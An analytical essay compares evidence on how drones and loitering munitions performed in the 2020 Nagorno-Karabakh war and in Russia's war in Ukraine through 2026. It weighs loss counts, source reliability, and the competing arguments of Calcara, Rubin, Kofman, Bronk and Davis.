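### Nagorno-Karabakh: 44 days in order

Nagorno-Karabakh lies within Azerbaijan's internationally recognised borders, but Armenians had controlled it since they won a war there in 1994. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020, and a Russian-brokered truce ended the fighting on 10 November.

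Azerbaijan had bought TB2s from Turkey that year, perhaps as late as June. It already had Israeli loitering munitions, which Calcara and colleagues count as 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks, ten Orbiter-3s and 100 SkyStrikers. It also had about 36 larger Israeli surveillance drones. Armenia had a few small reconnaissance drones and its own loitering munition, the HRESH.

Azerbaijan began the campaign by using old biplanes as decoys. It had fitted remote controls to about sixty An-2s, a Soviet crop-duster designed in the 1940s, and it flew some of them over the front. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the biplanes, the radar signals revealed the crews' positions.

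Turkish electronic warfare equipment then blinded many of the radars that were still working, according to Calcara and colleagues. The evidence for this is indirect. In *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War*, Rubin (2020), who founded Israel's missile defence organisation, based his case for jamming partly on Azerbaijani videos in which the antennas of Armenian launchers were still turning when the weapon struck. He reasoned that a TB2, with its 12-metre wingspan, should have been easy for radar to detect, so something must have blinded the radar. Azerbaijan had not admitted to any jamming.

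Other analysts explain the same videos without jamming. *Military lessons from Nagorno-Karabakh* (2020), from the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR, attributes the failure to 1980s radars that filter out small, slow objects so that crews can concentrate on fast jets. Armenia had not paid for the refit that would have changed this. CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* adds that TB2s flew too high for most of Armenia's older missiles, even when crews saw them. All three explanations, including jamming, could be true of different launchers.

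**Strikes on air defences.** Once Azerbaijan had located the launchers, it attacked them with TB2s, loitering munitions and missiles that home in on radar signals. Early in the war it hit S-300s, Armenia's largest and most expensive air-defence system, including some inside Armenia itself. CSIS and *A Look at the Military Lessons of the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (Kofman, 2020) both say the weapon was a loitering munition. Rubin thinks the Harop was too small for the S-300's ageing radar to detect. A former commander of the Armenian forces in Karabakh said they lost half their air defences and 40 percent of their artillery on the first morning, a remark repeated in The National's *Azerbaijan fixes up captured Armenian tanks from Nagorno-Karabakh war*.

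Azerbaijani drones could fly over the Armenian rear. They hit tanks, guns and supply trucks directly and also spotted targets for other weapons. The European Council on Foreign Relations describes a daily routine in which drones first found an Armenian position and then the reserves behind it. Artillery shelled the position while drones, rockets and cluster munitions kept the reserves from reaching it. Azerbaijani troops then attacked the isolated position, and the artillery restocked overnight. This was easier because a single mountain road often linked the front to the rear. Azerbaijan also fired an Israeli ballistic missile at a bridge that carried Armenian reinforcements, but images taken afterwards suggest that the bridge stayed usable.

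Azerbaijani ground troops advanced slowly, gaining about 20 kilometres in the first week and taking almost four weeks to overrun the southern lowlands. They then turned north towards the road that linked Karabakh to Armenia. About 400 special forces walked for five days through forests and ravines to reach the hilltop city of Shusha, which about 2,000 Armenians were defending. Fog kept the drones away, and the attackers fought tanks in the streets with portable rockets and missiles, helped by artillery. After Shusha fell, Armenia accepted the truce.

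Armenia had some success against the drones. According to CSIS, a Russian jammer called Polye-21 disrupted them, but only for four days. The Topchubashov Center, an Azerbaijani think tank and so not a neutral source, quotes the Karabakh Armenian leader, Arayik Harutyunyan, as saying that his side had defended itself from drones for "several days". Newer missile systems shot down a few drones late in the war. One article claimed that a Russian jammer at a base in Armenia brought down nine TB2s, but Calcara and colleagues count two TB2s and fifteen loitering munitions shot down in the whole war.

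### Which weapon destroyed what?

Both governments made false claims. An Azerbaijani count of Armenian tank losses, repeated in the press, exceeded the number of tanks Armenia had in service, according to ECFR. *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* (Hecht, 2022) mentions an Armenian general who resigned nine days after the war and said all his defence ministry's statements had been lies. Analysts have therefore relied on Oryx, a blog that logs each vehicle shown destroyed, damaged or captured in a photograph or video.

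Oryx (2020) recorded 1,676 Armenian losses, including 844 destroyed and 796 captured. Of the 255 tanks, Azerbaijan destroyed 146, damaged 6 and captured 103. Earlier counts were lower. On 2 November the list showed 177 Armenian tank losses and 26 Azerbaijani ones, and the Dupuy Institute's *Losses in latest Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (2020) repeated these figures but advised "considerable caution". Rubin found 185 Armenian tank losses in December. He concluded that Armenia had lost about half of its estimated 400 tanks, whereas Calcara and colleagues say a third were destroyed. Both can be true because Rubin's losses include captured tanks.

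Oryx lists the weapon responsible for each loss where it can. For example, it lists two early-model T-72 tanks, one destroyed by a loitering munition and the other by an anti-tank missile. The blog also keeps a list of the TB2's kills, which Oryx (2021) put at 884 across Syria, Libya, Iraq, Nagorno-Karabakh, Ukraine and three other wars. A running total for loitering munitions can't be as simple, because four Israeli types were used in Karabakh alone.

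Azerbaijan's stocks put a rough upper limit on how much its loitering munitions could have destroyed. If it had 240 and Armenia shot down fifteen, at most 225 could have hit anything. If each of those had destroyed a different vehicle or gun on Oryx's list, they would account for about 27 percent of the 844 destroyed. Their real share was probably lower, since some missed and others hit bunkers or soldiers, which the list leaves out. The limit would be higher if Israel delivered more during the war, as Borchert and colleagues think likely. Even so, other weapons must have destroyed most of the equipment on the list. The TB2 was well suited to destroying much of it, because it could land, rearm and attack again.

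Loitering munitions seem to have mattered more against air defences than one would expect from their numbers. Asia Times judged from footage circulating during the Nagorno-Karabakh war that they had knocked out the high-value air-defence targets, while both drones and loitering munitions had knocked out tanks. But observers could not always tell which weapon had hit a target. Oryx (2022) listed four howitzers and four S-300 launchers among Armenia's losses in a shorter border war two years later. It credited the TB2 drone with all four howitzers and one launcher, and a loitering munition with another launcher. It listed the other two launchers as "destroyed by TB2 or loitering munition".

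The figures for air-defence losses in 2020 vary even more:

| Source | Armenian air-defence losses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Calcara and colleagues | About 60 systems, mainly the Soviet-era Osa and Strela-10 | Press analysis, Oryx and think-tank reports |
| Rubin | 26 systems and 14 radars | Oryx, as of December 2020 |
| The National | Half of all anti-aircraft resources on the first morning, and four of six Tor systems in all | A former Armenian commander |
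| CSIS | Seven S-300 launchers, two guidance stations and one radar | A claim by Azerbaijan's president, which CSIS thought might be exaggerated |

Calcara and colleagues' figure of 60 exceeds the 40 systems Rubin thought Armenia owned. Rubin's estimate is probably too low, because Armenia had recently bought 35 second-hand Osas from Jordan alone. His conclusion that barely a third of the systems survived is therefore unreliable too, though the losses were severe by every account.

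Visual lists undercount losses, but a more serious weakness is that they probably overstate the share of equipment that drones destroyed themselves and miss much of their work as spotters. Unlike an artillery shell, a TB2 or a Harop films its own attack, and Azerbaijan's defence ministry published the videos and showed them on billboards in Baku. If artillery destroyed a gun that a drone had found, the wreck may never have been photographed, or the drone may not have been credited. The lists also omit deaths. Hecht notes that Azerbaijan flew about 600 sorties with manned aircraft, mostly attack jets and helicopters, and that only anecdotes survive about what they hit.

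Nearly half of the recorded Armenian losses were captured vehicles, which Azerbaijani soldiers had to reach on the ground. But Armenian crews may have abandoned many of them because drones had cut off their fuel, ammunition and support.

### The argument that little had changed

Calcara and colleagues, including Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who had made the sceptical forecast in 2016, tested the idea of a drone revolution. Their theory starts with the 1960s, when better sensors and guided missiles let forces hit almost anything they could see. Since then, they argue, air warfare has been a contest between hiding and finding. An air-defence crew has to switch on its radar to find aircraft, but the signal helps the enemy find the crew. A pilot has to enter defended airspace to find targets, and an aircraft stands out against an empty sky. The side with the better combination of equipment, training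 and coordination wins, whether or not its aircraft have pilots.

From this they derived three expectations that contradict the idea of a drone revolution. Drones would not favour the attacker in general, because losses would depend on how well each side performed in the contest. Drones would help the stronger side more than the weaker one, because they need jammers, communications and skilled crews. And they would not make close combat unnecessary, because soldiers could still hide.

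Nagorno-Karabakh met all three expectations, in their account. Armenia's air defences were mostly obsolete, and their radars could not share data. Its soldiers moved in the open, in daylight and in groups, and kept doing so for days after the first strikes. The two countries had spent about the same on defence in 2000, $141 million for Azerbaijan and $152 million for Armenia, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion and Armenia $638 million. Turkey supplied Azerbaijan with drones, electronic warfare units, target-spotting aircraft and experienced advisers, and by some accounts Turkish commanders oversaw the drone campaign. As Armenia, the weaker side, began to lose, it fired ballistic missiles rather than turning to drones.

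Calcara and colleagues' best evidence is the comparison between the two wars. Similar drones took heavy losses in Libya but flew almost freely in Karabakh until Armenia deployed better jammers and missiles. The results should not have varied so much if the aircraft alone explained them. They also concede that drones worked in conventional fighting in both wars, which some earlier sceptics had not expected.

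One weakness of the study by Calcara and colleagues is that part of its test does not distinguish a drone revolution from an advantage in skill and equipment. They wrote that a drone revolution should produce at least one of three results: low drone losses, successful strikes on defended territory, or the systematic destruction of air defences. Azerbaijan achieved more than one of these in the first days of the Karabakh war. They attribute this to Azerbaijan's superior skill and equipment, which is plausible, but someone who believed in a drone revolution would have predicted the same results.

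Second, they have little independent evidence of skill. They say Azerbaijan was clearly more proficient, but according to ECFR, the Armenian army had been tactically better before the war, with better officers and more motivated soldiers. Perhaps the Armenians had better infantry and worse air-defence crews. But an analyst can't infer skill from the result of a battle and then use it to explain that result.

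Third, they studied only large reusable drones, the class weighing more than 600 kilograms at take-off. They describe loitering munitions as important against Armenian radars, but their conclusions do not cover those weapons. Borchert and colleagues also see continuity rather than revolution, but loitering munitions were the only uncrewed systems they found in mass use in the four wars they compared.

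### The argument that much had changed

Rubin called the Nagorno-Karabakh war the first that uncrewed aircraft had won. Azerbaijan's victory did not surprise him, since the country was richer and had a larger army, but the way it won did. The ground offensive was slow, no large battles between the two armies were reported, and the tanks seem never to have come within range of each other. In his view, drones destroyed the armour, artillery and supplies of troops who were otherwise holding their fortified positions, until the troops had to retreat.

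Rubin cautioned that the weather was good until the last week and that Armenia never used its new Russian Su-30 fighters, which could have hunted the drones. ECFR blames Russia for keeping the aircraft on the ground, while other analysts point out that the pilots had hardly trained on them and that the jets' weapons had not arrived. Rubin also said that a powerful jammer might have turned the battle if Armenia had had one earlier.

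Hecht disputes that drones cleared a path for the Azerbaijani infantry. Azerbaijan admitted to at least 2,900 dead, slightly more than the 2,718 that Armenia reported, according to Rubin. Rubin uses similar numbers to argue that Armenian soldiers resisted fiercely on the ground, and he infers that air attacks killed some Armenians but hardly any Azerbaijanis. Hecht concludes that advanced air forces had very little to learn from the war, but that ground and air-defence forces had to prepare for air threats that even poor armies could now pose.

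*The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (2020), published by RUSI during the fighting, found nothing revolutionary in Azerbaijan's plan, which resembled an American doctrine from the Cold War. But RUSI was impressed that a country with a defence budget of about $2 billion could now hit command posts, reserves and supplies far behind the front without a strong air force. Azerbaijani losses were concentrated at the front, while Armenian losses occurred throughout the rear. Loitering munitions also exploited a gap in existing defences, because they were hard to detect and, at around $70,000 for a Harpy, cheap enough to exhaust interceptors that cost millions. Still, RUSI thought no weapon was transformative on its own, and that suitable jammers and short-range defences could stop both loitering munitions and TB2 drones.

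### Between the two

Kofman, an American specialist on the Russian military, described the drones as "an evolution more so than a revolution" in air power. Armies had known for decades what aircraft could do to a large ground force with poor air defences, but now a small country could afford to do it, and the weapons were spreading faster than the defences against them. He thought the war had proved that old Soviet air defences could not cope with modern drones. He would not extend this conclusion to Russia or China, whose defences were denser and better connected.

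Kofman admitted that he and many other analysts had expected the mountains to protect the defenders and Armenia to do much better than it did. In hindsight he called expectations of a stalemate "incredibly rosy". In October, during the war, he and a colleague had written on War on the Rocks, a website about defence, that drones were playing a crucial role because air defences made manned aircraft risky for both sides to use. He had recognised the importance of drones but still misjudged the result, partly because Azerbaijan destroyed equipment for about two weeks without gaining much ground before the front quickly gave way. Kofman thought Armenia would probably have lost whatever it did, though not so badly if it had learned from Azerbaijan's use of loitering munitions in 2016.

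CSIS described the drones as game-changing but attributed their success to Armenia's shortage of suitable defences and Azerbaijan's use of drones together with artillery. Its main lesson was that armies need better camouflage and air defence against every kind of threat at every height and range.

### Which claims can the evidence settle?

Drones did not win the Nagorno-Karabakh war alone. Infantry took Shusha in fog, artillery did much of the killing, and Azerbaijan lost thousands of lives. The evidence cannot show whether Azerbaijan could have won without drones. Kofman judged that Armenia was outmatched in every respect, so it is plausible that Azerbaijan would have won anyway. The war would plausibly have been longer and bloodier, though, since Rubin describes Armenian tanks and guns being destroyed before they could fight.

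The evidence establishes that drones, given enough support, could destroy a great deal of heavy equipment in a war between two armies with air defences. Oryx's documentation is strong enough to show this even if some of its attributions are wrong. Calcara and colleagues, Kofman and Rubin all accept this conclusion.

Whether drones help the weak against the strong depends on which countries you compare. Calcara and colleagues argue that within each war, the better-supported side gained more from them. But RUSI was comparing Azerbaijan with the great powers, which were once the only countries able to strike accurately so far behind a front. Both claims can be true, because a weapon can widen the gap between two small countries while narrowing the gap between a small country and a large one.

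Neither war showed how the TB2 or the Harop would fare against a modern, connected air defence with trained crews. The LNA had modern Pantsirs but lacked the radars and training to support them, and Armenia had mostly old systems that could not share information. Armenia's modern systems arrived late or in small numbers. They shot down some drones, which gives sceptics some support, but the sample is far too small to estimate a loss rate.

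The evidence is weakest on what loitering munitions could do in large numbers. ECFR reported that the Harop kept working under jamming, though less well, because unlike the larger drones it did not need a guidance link. That would remove one of the sceptics' main objections. But a stock of about 240, used over 44 days against an army that could shoot down only a few, could not show what would happen if both sides had thousands and kept adapting to each other.

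## What have one-way drones done in Ukraine since 2022?

Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 started a long war between two large armies that both had capable air defences and jammers. Drones had not been tested under those conditions in Libya or Nagorno-Karabakh. Neither side won control of the air, and each kept changing its drones as the other learned to stop them. By 2025 Russia and Ukraine together were building about five million FPV drones a year.

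### The TB2 in 2022

Ukraine entered the war with the TB2, the reusable Turkish drone that had done well for Azerbaijan. In the first days TB2s struck Russian armoured columns and helped stop them, and supporters raised money to buy more. By the summer a Ukrainian air force pilot was calling TB2s "almost useless", because the Russians had built up good air defences.

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues quoted that pilot in *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (2022) and gave the physical reason. A drone of this size returns a clear radar echo. Russian early-warning radars can detect one about 200 kilometres away, and missile-guidance radars can track it from about 110. Flying low delays detection by ground radar, but a radar on a mast, mountain or aircraft can detect a low-flying drone from much further away. Another Ukrainian pilot estimated a 90 percent chance that the Russians would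 shoot down a Gray Eagle, a larger American drone that Washington had discussed selling to Ukraine.

An army can lose most of its one-way drones and still gain more than it loses, so these drones avoid part of the problem behind the TB2's decline. That decline is the sceptics' best evidence from this war, but the TB2 costs millions of dollars and is meant to return from its missions.

### The Lancet

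Russia's best-known loitering munition is the Lancet, a small drone that an operator steers by its camera, usually onto a target that a reconnaissance drone has already found. Russian units have used it mainly against howitzers, air-defence vehicles and other valuable equipment behind the front, much as Azerbaijan used the Harop. Ukrainian crews responded with decoys and with nets and metal cages, which can catch the munition before it reaches its target. Reliable figures for the Lancet's price, output and hit rate are scarce.

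The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported shooting down 809 Lancets in October, along with 7,143 Shahed-type drones and decoys and 1,104 reconnaissance drones (*Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October*, 2026). It also reported neutralising more than 43,000 "tactical-level" drones, the small ones used near the front. Lancets were therefore under 2 percent of the drones that Ukraine said it stopped. Interceptions are a poor guide to launches, but the gap is so wide that Lancets must be a small share of launches too. The Lancet best fits the definition of a loitering munition, but it has mattered less in Ukraine than two related weapons, the Shahed and the FPV drone.

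### The Shahed and its successors

Russia began launching Iranian Shaheds at Ukrainian cities and power stations in the autumn of 2022 and later built its own version, the Geran-2. Launch numbers stayed modest for two years. According to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, Russia launched about 200 a week in September 2024 and more than 1,000 a week by March 2025. The British defence ministry, quoted in Ukrinform's *British intelligence* (2026), estimated that Russia launched about 55,000 one-way drones in 2025, five times as many as in 2024. In April 2026 Russia launched more than 8,000, the highest monthly total up to then in the data used by Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, May 13, 2026* (2026).

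*Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, a CSIS study, reports that about 90 percent of the Shahed drones in its data never reached their targets, while 89.9 percent of Iskander-M ballistic missiles did. Russia therefore needed about ten Shaheds, or slightly more than one Iskander, for each target struck. At those rates, the Shahed is the cheaper way to hit a target if it costs less than a ninth as much as the missile. Outside estimates generally put a Shahed in the tens of thousands of dollars and an Iskander in the millions, which is well under a ninth. This comparison overstates the Shahed's advantage, though, because its warhead is much smaller and each hit does less damage.

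Drones that fail to reach their targets can also be useful to Russia, since they use up interceptors that might have stopped a missile. Ukraine responded with cheaper ways to stop the drones. Its crews fired heavy machine guns at them and sent false satellite signals to push them off course. CSIS found that Ukraine came to rely on electronic warfare because there were too many Shaheds each night to shoot down.

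Interceptor drones, cheap aircraft that chase and destroy other drones, began to work on a large scale in 2026. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), which follows the contest week by week, reports that Ukrainian interceptors flew nearly 55 percent more sorties in March than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. Russia launched 2,500 drones in a single week in May, and then its attacks fell noticeably.

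Russia then fitted its drones with jet engines. The jet version, which Ukraine lists as the Shahed-238, is faster than the propeller type and harder to intercept. Russia launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for not anticipating this, although Ukrainian firms had started work on faster interceptors by the autumn.

For the last week of November, Ukraine's General Staff reported that its forces had shot down 77 percent of the jet drones and neutralised 91 percent of the others. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 jets were not shot down and roughly 70 other drones got past. Those figures imply that Russia launched about 1,100 jets and 780 other drones, so jets made up around three-fifths of the launches and nearly four-fifths of the drones that Ukraine failed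 to stop.

Even short-range forecasts of this campaign can be poor. On 16 November, Ukraine's prime minister said that Russia could launch 6,500 jet drones that month (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, counted 6,421 long-range drones of all types, of which about 44 percent, or roughly 2,800, were jets. The tally covers only night attacks, but Russia would have had to launch more jets by day than by night to reach 6,500.

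All these totals rest largely on Ukrainian air force reports, and some are inconsistent. The same tally lists at least 159 missiles launched in November but 194 shot down. For October, the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gave a figure more than 2,000 below the ministry's 7,143. The ministry's total includes decoys, which probably explains most of the difference. Shooting down a decoy raises the interception rate without protecting anything, so the rate for armed drones may be lower than the reported rate.

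Ukraine also attacks Russian refineries, factories and bases with long-range drones. Only about 10 percent of them reach their targets at well-defended sites, according to a RUSI study summarised in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. That is close to the Shahed's rate. But Russia cannot defend every site, so Ukrainian planners look for undefended ones and for places with flammable material, where a few drones can start a much larger fire. Hammes recommended this method in 2016, calling it "bringing the detonator". In November 2026 the Russian defence ministry claimed to have destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones, a figure nobody outside Russia can check. It is more than twice the number Russia launched in Owl Insight's tally.

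### FPV drones

Most FPV drones in Ukraine are quadcopters with small warheads, which pilots use against soldiers, vehicles and the entrances of shelters. Both sides have used them in great numbers since 2023. A typical one costs hundreds of dollars. The price of one Javelin, the American guided anti-tank missile, would buy more than 130 FPVs, according to *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025), an article in the US Army War College's journal. An FPV also flies over four times as far as a Javelin and weighs about a third as much. A Javelin gunner has to fire from the open, and the dust and heat of the launch reveal the position, while a drone pilot can work from a trench or a cellar.

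Ukraine produced more than two million FPVs in 2024, according to President Zelenskyy. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, puts 2025 production at close to three million for Ukraine and around two million for Russia. Ukrainian industry's target of 4.5 million drones for that year covered all types, not just FPVs.

Neither army publishes a reliable hit rate. The airpower specialist Justin Bronk, in RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'*, says that usually only a small fraction of the drones Ukraine launches reach their targets, and fewer still do decisive damage. Davis uses one in ten as an illustration. At that rate, 130 FPVs would score 13 hits for the price of one Javelin, and they would break even with one hit in 130. This comparison treats a hit from a small charge as equal to a hit from a Javelin and leaves out the cost of the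 crew. Including both reduces the FPV's advantage, but it could shrink a lot before it disappeared.

Both armies first relied on jamming to stop drones, and jammers spread from special units to individual vehicles and trenches. Drone makers changed frequencies, and jammers were then adjusted to cover the new ones.

From 2024, some drones used fibre-optic control instead of a radio link. The drone unwinds a thin glass thread as it flies, and the thread carries the video and steering commands, so there is no radio signal to jam or to help the enemy locate the pilot. Carrying the spool adds weight and reduces range. Bronk (2025), in *America's Drone Delusion*, published by Foreign Affairs, put the maximum range of the longest-range models in common use at about 15 miles, or 24 kilometres. Some makers have added terminal guidance instead of using fibre.

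Because jammers cannot stop fibre-optic drones, both sides have also turned to physical obstacles. Russian vehicles and positions now have nets, bar armour and padding, and shooting at drones is a central part of Russian recruits' short training. The Russians also began to hunt Ukrainian drone pilots. In the summer of 2024 they set up a specialised drone organisation called Rubicon, and Bronk reports that casualties among Ukrainian operators rose quickly during the spring and summer of 2025 as Russian troops located their hiding places and hit them with artillery, glide bombs and drones.

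The range of Russian drones also kept growing. From January 2026, Russian developers added Starlink satellite terminals to drones on a large scale. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* judges that this extended the reach of Russian FPVs and exposed Ukrainian supply routes further from the front.

Soldiers use the term "kill zone" for the strip where drones can find and hit anyone who moves. As it widens, the wounded wait longer for treatment. The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) describes a Ukrainian soldier who left the front on a remote-controlled ground vehicle after a drone shattered their knee. Ukraine's ground drones carried out more than 7,000 supply, evacuation and other missions in January 2026.

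### Who counted the casualties?

The evidence on what caused Russian losses in the first two years of the war is descriptive. Bronk credits Ukraine's early victories to massed artillery, guided anti-tank missiles and determined infantry, and dates the dominance of drones at the front to 2024. Percentages are from later in the war, and different sources measured different things.

Two of the rows below are calculations that divide the Ukrainian defence ministry's monthly count of drone casualties, published in ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026), by estimates of all Russian losses. The April estimate is 35,203, a figure from Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, reported by The Kyiv Independent. The June estimate is about 39,300, from Euromaidan Press. The last row comes from *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas,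 2026), which reports remarks Fedorov made after leaving office.

| Period | Share due to drones | Who counted | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Up to 70% | Bronk | Casualties, in some parts of the front |
| 2025 | 50% | Davis, citing reported losses | Russian T-90 tanks lost to FPVs |
| April 2026 | 96% | Ministry count divided by Fedorov's total | Russians killed or seriously wounded |
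| June 2026 | 69% | Ministry count divided by Euromaidan Press's total | Russian losses |
| Mid-2026 | Up to 90% | Euromaidan Press | Russian casualties from FPVs |
| September 2026 | Over 95% | Fedorov | Battlefield strikes |

The share has certainly risen, but sources differ on how much. Euromaidan Press attributes up to 90 percent of casualties to FPVs, but its own June total and the ministry's drone count together give 69 percent. When a figure is given as "up to", readers could also mistake a high figure for one sector for an average.

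The ministry's count for 2026 reached 302,000 Russian casualties by 25 October, with monthly figures ranging from 26,204 in February to 33,989 in March. The ministry says that video in DELTA, the army's combat data system, documents every strike, and that Brave1, a government defence-technology body, verifies it. That procedure is stricter than most armies use, but a video can show an explosion beside a soldier without showing how badly he was hurt, and two units may film strikes on the same man. It is also unclear which wounded soldiers the count includes. ArmyInform calls the losses "casualties", while Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, describes March's total as soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded.

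*Russian Blood and Treasure* (McCabe, 2026), a CSIS report from July, independently estimates that Russia has suffered about 1.4 million casualties since 2022, including 450,000 deaths. CSIS's monthly figure for 2026, quoted in NV's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses at nearly 8-to-1, CSIS says* (2026), is over 30,000 killed, wounded and missing from all causes. The ministry's average from January to September is about 30,400 from drones alone. If both are accurate, drones cause nearly all Russian casualties, and artillery, mines and bombs cause very few. More likely, the ministry's count is somewhat high, CSIS's is somewhat low, or both. Both counts show that Russia is losing soldiers very quickly, and CSIS attributes the recent change in the loss ratio largely to drones.

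The ministry's monthly numbers have also stayed fairly flat. According to Forces News (2026), Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, wanted the country's drone forces to cause up to 50,000 casualties a month by the end of the year. October was on course for about 34,500. Ukraine has not run out of drones, so the limit is probably Russian countermeasures, the supply of trained crews or the number of Russians who show themselves.

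### Why a share of strikes is a poor measure

Drones' share of casualties can rise even when drones cause no more casualties than before. Suppose an army causes 1,000 enemy casualties a month, 700 with artillery and 300 with drones. If shells then run short and artillery casualties fall to 100, the drones' share rises from 30 to 75 percent, although drones still cause 300 casualties a month and the army's total has fallen to 400.

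Bronk argues in a RUSI essay that shortages of soldiers, ammunition and equipment drove Ukraine's move to drones as much as any preference for them. Many Ukrainian commanders still prize ordinary artillery and anti-tank missiles for stopping an assault, because these weapons respond faster than FPV drones and knock out vehicles more reliably.

Static front lines also raise drones' share of casualties. An FPV takes time to launch and reach its target, which would matter a great deal in a fast-moving battle. When the front barely moves, troops on both sides stay within range for months, so drone operators get many chances to hit them. Ukraine also has few infantry left to inflict casualties by other means. Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, reports sectors where at most 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front, and frontline units that often have only 50 to 60 percent of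 their intended strength.

Video evidence also distorts the numbers, as it did in Nagorno-Karabakh, because it overrepresents drones' own strikes and leaves out their spotting for artillery.

Analysts would like to know how many casualties Ukraine would have caused and suffered without drones, all else being equal, but nobody can observe that. The change in losses and territory over time is a better guide than the share of strikes, although several other things changed in the same years.

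### Bronk's case against copying Ukraine

Bronk agrees with enthusiasts that small drones have fundamentally changed infantry combat, and he calls them the main source of attrition against Russian troops. But he disagrees that Western armies, and above all the United States, should rely on them.

Bronk's case in Foreign Affairs begins with the conditions that let drones flourish in Ukraine. The front is more than 600 miles long and thinly held. Neither side controls the air, both lost their best armoured units early, and neither has managed a large combined attack by tanks, infantry and artillery since mid-2023. Small groups of infantry probe fixed lines through minefields while shells are scarce. Cheap drones suit this kind of war, and Bronk sees no reason to expect the next war to resemble it.

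In the companion essay for RUSI, Bronk also says that drones owe part of their success to other weapons. Minefields hold Russian troops in place, and artillery, rockets and cruise missiles force them to disperse. Without that pressure, the Russians could concentrate on stopping drones, and Bronk considers their defences against drones the most formidable in the world already. An army that bought drones instead of shells and bombs would therefore find each drone less effective than in Ukraine.

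He also doubts that drones have decided the battles that mattered most. He says Russian glide bombs did more than drones to dislodge Ukrainian defenders in 2024 and 2025. These bombs weigh 500 to 3,000 kilograms and have wings that let them glide to their targets. Russian jets drop hundreds of them a week from more than 40 miles behind the front, beyond the reach of most Ukrainian defences. They can demolish deep shelters that an FPV cannot damage, and they were especially damaging to fortified towns such as Chasiv Yar. Meanwhile, Ukraine was still slowly losing ground despite being a world leader in drone warfare.

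Bronk's last argument is about China. A war over Taiwan would be fought mostly in the air and at sea, over thousands of miles, so a drone with a range of 15 miles would not help a fleet or an air force coming from Guam. Small drones cannot shoot down ballistic missiles or high-flying jets. Drones that could make the journey would probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, and the uncrewed jets meant to accompany American fighters are expected to cost up to $30 million, so both would be too expensive to throw away in swarms. China has the world's largest drone industry, but he points out that its armed forces still spend mainly on crewed aircraft, warships and missiles.

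Calcara and colleagues argued in 2022 that a drone good enough to survive in defended airspace needs equipment that makes it less expendable, and that better computing helps defenders as well as attackers. *Drones Are Not the Future of War*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, repeats the older objection that drones cannot take or hold ground and adds that they cannot make a population submit.

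### Replies to the sceptics

Davis thinks the main change is what he calls the "mass effect". Armies need to gather troops to take or hold a position, but where cheap drones are everywhere, gathering troops gets them killed. He thinks people arguing over whether drones favour attack or defence miss this change.

He explains it with two old models of combat. Frederick Lanchester's equations, from the First World War, describe forces that fire continuously at each other. Doubling the size of a force makes it four times as powerful, because it deals twice the damage and spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets, so commanders should concentrate their forces. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, devised a model for missiles, which arrive in bursts and can be shot down by the target. In its simplest form, the number of vehicles or ships lost is the number of accurate missiles that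 are not stopped, divided by the number of hits needed to destroy one vehicle or ship.

If ten vehicles can each stop two drones and each take two hits to destroy, twenty accurate drones destroy none of them, thirty destroy five, and forty destroy all ten. Once the vehicles have stopped as many drones as they can, every additional pair destroys another vehicle, which is why large numbers of cheap drones can beat a few excellent machines. Davis concludes that troops should stay dispersed until they have suppressed the enemy's drones, then come together for the assault.

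The same equation supports Bronk. If each vehicle in the example could stop four drones, the forty would achieve nothing. So the two writers disagree mainly over whether defences will improve faster than drones get cheaper and more numerous. So far, the war in Ukraine has not clearly proved either of them right. Interceptor drones caught up with the Shahed in the spring of 2026 and fell behind again that summer. Jammers defeated many FPVs until fibre-optic control arrived.

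Bronk's point about scarcity is also open to challenge. A long war uses up shells faster than factories make them, so the shortage that pushed Ukraine towards drones could easily recur elsewhere. Davis notes that American production of 155-millimetre shells totals about 50,000 a month, while one Ukrainian firm makes more than 30,000 drones a month.

Bronk's claim that drones had not stopped Russia from advancing was true in 2025, but it is now the most outdated. Russia had a net loss of 45 square miles in the four weeks to 12 May 2026, according to Russia Matters. The Kyiv Independent described the Russian advance as largely stalled, but also cited DeepState, a Ukrainian monitoring group, as reporting that Russia occupied another 141 square kilometres in April. CSIS estimated that Russia suffered nearly 8 casualties for every Ukrainian casualty in the first half of 2026, up from 2 to 3 for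 much of the war. It also judged that Russia was probably losing more soldiers each month than the roughly 27,000 it recruited.

CSIS credited Ukraine's drones with much of that change. According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine gains advantage on battlefield thanks to drones* (2026), analysts at the Institute for the Study of War thought Ukraine's medium-range strikes were helping to halt the Russian advance. They confirmed 41 of these strikes in January, 61 in February and 115 in March, mostly against Russian logistics, equipment and troops.

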